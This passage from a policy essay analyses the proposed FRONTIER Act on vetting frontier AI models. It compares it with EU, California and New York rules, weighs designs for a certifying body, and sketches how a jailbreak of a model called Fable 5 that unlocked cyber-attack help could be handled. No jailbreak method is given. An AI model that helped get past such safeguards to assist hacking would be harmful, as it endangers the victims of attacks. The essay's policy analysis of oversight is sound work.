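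Even after a bad report, only the commerce secretary can stop a release, by finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A cyber-capable model is probably more likely to do harm through many smaller attacks. If criminals used a model in a thousand attacks that each did $5 million in damage, the total would be $5 billion, but no single attack would come close to the limit.

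The FRONTIER Act also puts the burden of proof on the government. A developer that didn't supply the required evidence would fail under the default rules suggested earlier, but under the Act it could pay a fine and keep its model on sale, unless the secretary found, without that evidence, that a catastrophe was imminent.

If the secretary does act, the procedure is as follows:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this in an emergency.
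2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must then reach a decision within 30 days and has to show adequate evidence.
3. The secretary can issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it after making a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

No court could review the provisional order before the final order, except on constitutional claims. The directive against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under the bill it could have begun and ended before a judge considered the facts. The government would at least have had to describe the danger, state what would end the suspension and send the order to Congress within three days.

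The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That seems to rule out another directive like June's, but the protection depends on the reason officials give. They could cite some other threat to national security, or the company's control over its own models, and argue that the clause doesn't apply.

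The bill's timetable is also slow. The department would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing assessors, and developers could wait up to a year after the first license was issued before being assessed. Even if the department met its deadline and issued a license the same day, the first compulsory assessment might come 18 months after the bill became law. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that the best models can handle would have grown 32-fold by then (2^(18/3.6)). The department could raise the bill's thresholds for company size and computing power, but it could not lower them to cover a small developer with a very capable model.

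### What Europe, California and New York require

The European Union already has stronger powers than the United States. Its AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, as RUSI notes. These powers are set out in a published law. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the European Commission can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine developers that refuse.

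Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also accept outside testing of their riskiest models, but they don't have to wait for anyone's approval before release. The code exempts models similar to one already shown to be safe, and developers that search for a qualified evaluator but can't find one. Because so few assessors are available, the second exception could matter a great deal. The code requires "appropriate access" for evaluators but doesn't define it, and RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator.

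California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to state, at each release, how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act closely follows the California law and takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to hire an independent assessor, so a company can comply by disclosing that outside evaluators did very little.

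The FRONTIER Act would therefore require more outside assessment than either state, but it would also stop states from going further. According to Mollenkamp, a June draft would have limited that ban to three years, but the July text has no end date. The text bars "new" obligations on developers, which leaves some doubt about whether it affects state laws already in force. If the federal rules proved weak, states could no longer try stronger ones.

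### Three ways to build the body

Congress could give a government agency the power to approve models. It could instead let government-accredited private certifiers decide, or keep certification voluntary and reward it with protection from lawsuits.

| | Government licensor | Accredited private certifiers | Voluntary certification with limited liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Good on secret threats; limited by government pay | Good, if enough qualified firms exist | Good, if enough qualified firms exist |
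| Speed | Vulnerable to budget cuts and shutdowns | Fast, if certifiers have spare staff | Fast, because a developer can release without waiting |
| Resistance to industry pressure | Moderate | Poor if developers choose and pay the certifier | Poor, because a developer can walk away |
| Resistance to political pressure | Poor if officials can dismiss the decision-maker | Moderate; officials can threaten the accreditation | Good inside the scheme, but officials can still use other laws |

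A government licensor can see classified intelligence about attackers and has the clearest power to refuse a release, and the public can hold someone responsible for its decisions. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) argues that mandatory vetting would add little security while harming innovation and competition. The likely harm depends largely on how long vetting delays a release, and a 30-day review would keep that delay short.

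Political pressure is the greater danger for a licensor. Other government departments pressed FedRAMP to approve GCC High, and a president could just as easily press an agency to refuse a company he disliked. The traditional defense is a board whose members serve fixed terms and can be fired only for misconduct. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect agency heads from being fired, so fixed terms may offer little protection.

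Private certifiers would be harder for a president to control, because he couldn't dismiss their staff. They could also pay staff more than the government does. Ball takes much of this design from the scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposes that private regulators compete so that their methods keep up with the technology. Competition on methods would be useful, as long as the body, not the developer, assigned and paid the certifiers.

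Accreditation also gives politicians a way to pressure assessors. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department revoke an assessor's license when new technology makes its methods obsolete. This power is sensible in such a fast-changing field, but officials could easily abuse it to threaten an assessor that had cleared a disfavored company. An assessor should be able to finish its current work while it appeals, unless the department has evidence of fraud.

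Voluntary certification leaves least for politicians to control, since no one needs permission to release a model. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, originally proposed giving developers a defense against some lawsuits if a private body had certified their models. The reward works only if developers expect to lose lawsuits. Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance each year that criminals will use its model to do $2 billion of damage, and a 10% chance that a court would then make it pay. Complete immunity would be worth

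0.05 × 0.10 × $2 billion = $10 million a year

At the earlier rate of 1% of sales, a single 30-day delay would cost a company of Anthropic's size $55 million. The company would accept that delay to get immunity only if its chance of losing in court were above 55%. So high a chance is unlikely in hacking cases, where the victim may never learn which model the attacker used. The developers that joined would mostly be those whose reviews caused little delay, and a reckless competitor could stay out. If a certified model caused a disaster, the victims would bear a loss that the developer might otherwise have paid.

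Combining the first two designs looks best. The body would assign and pay private assessors to test the models, and a small public board would decide based on the evidence. The government would keep the power to refuse a model, but no official could do so without test results from people outside the government.

Any such law would also have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that export controls on language models threaten free expression because code is a form of speech. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights are also speech. A law based on a model's measured ability to break into computers should be easier to defend than one that restricts what a model may discuss.

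### Protecting a company the government dislikes

The board would need rules that reveal unequal treatment. Before restricting a model, it should have to run the same test on comparable models already on sale, publish the results and explain any difference in treatment. Anthropic said in June that other public models gave as much help as the jailbroken Fable 5. Outsiders could have checked that claim if a comparison of this kind had been published.

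The law should also cover every restriction that officials impose because of a model's hacking ability, whichever statute they cite. This would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act's clause. The Pentagon could still decline to buy Claude, as any customer can, but it could not use a claim about the model's hacking ability to stop others from buying it.

A president may sometimes have secret intelligence that justifies acting before the board can. The law could let the president suspend a model for seven days by signing a public order, while the board and a judge receive the secret evidence. Only the board could extend the suspension, and the president could not issue a second order on the same facts.

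Under these rules, the events of June might have gone like this:

| Time | What would happen |
|---|---|
| First day | Amazon reports the jailbreak. The board orders Anthropic to send all of Fable 5's cyber requests to its weaker fallback model. Other uses continue everywhere. |
| Days 2–4 | Assessors reproduce the jailbreak and try the same requests on competing models. |
| Day 5 | The board publishes its findings, leaving out the method. It either ends the restriction or states what Anthropic has to fix. If competing models give the same help, it applies the same rule to them. |
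| By day 10 | A judge hears any appeal. |
| Within a week of a repair | Assessors test it, and the board restores the function if it works. |

Mythos 5 would have stayed available throughout, because its users already had the cyber functions that the jailbreak unlocked. Anthropic's foreign employees could have kept working on the repair.

An administration could still punish a company in other ways, such as canceling its contracts or opening investigations. The board could not prevent that, and the company would have to go to court, as Anthropic did. But if officials justified the punishment by calling a model dangerous, the company could give the judge the board's test results.
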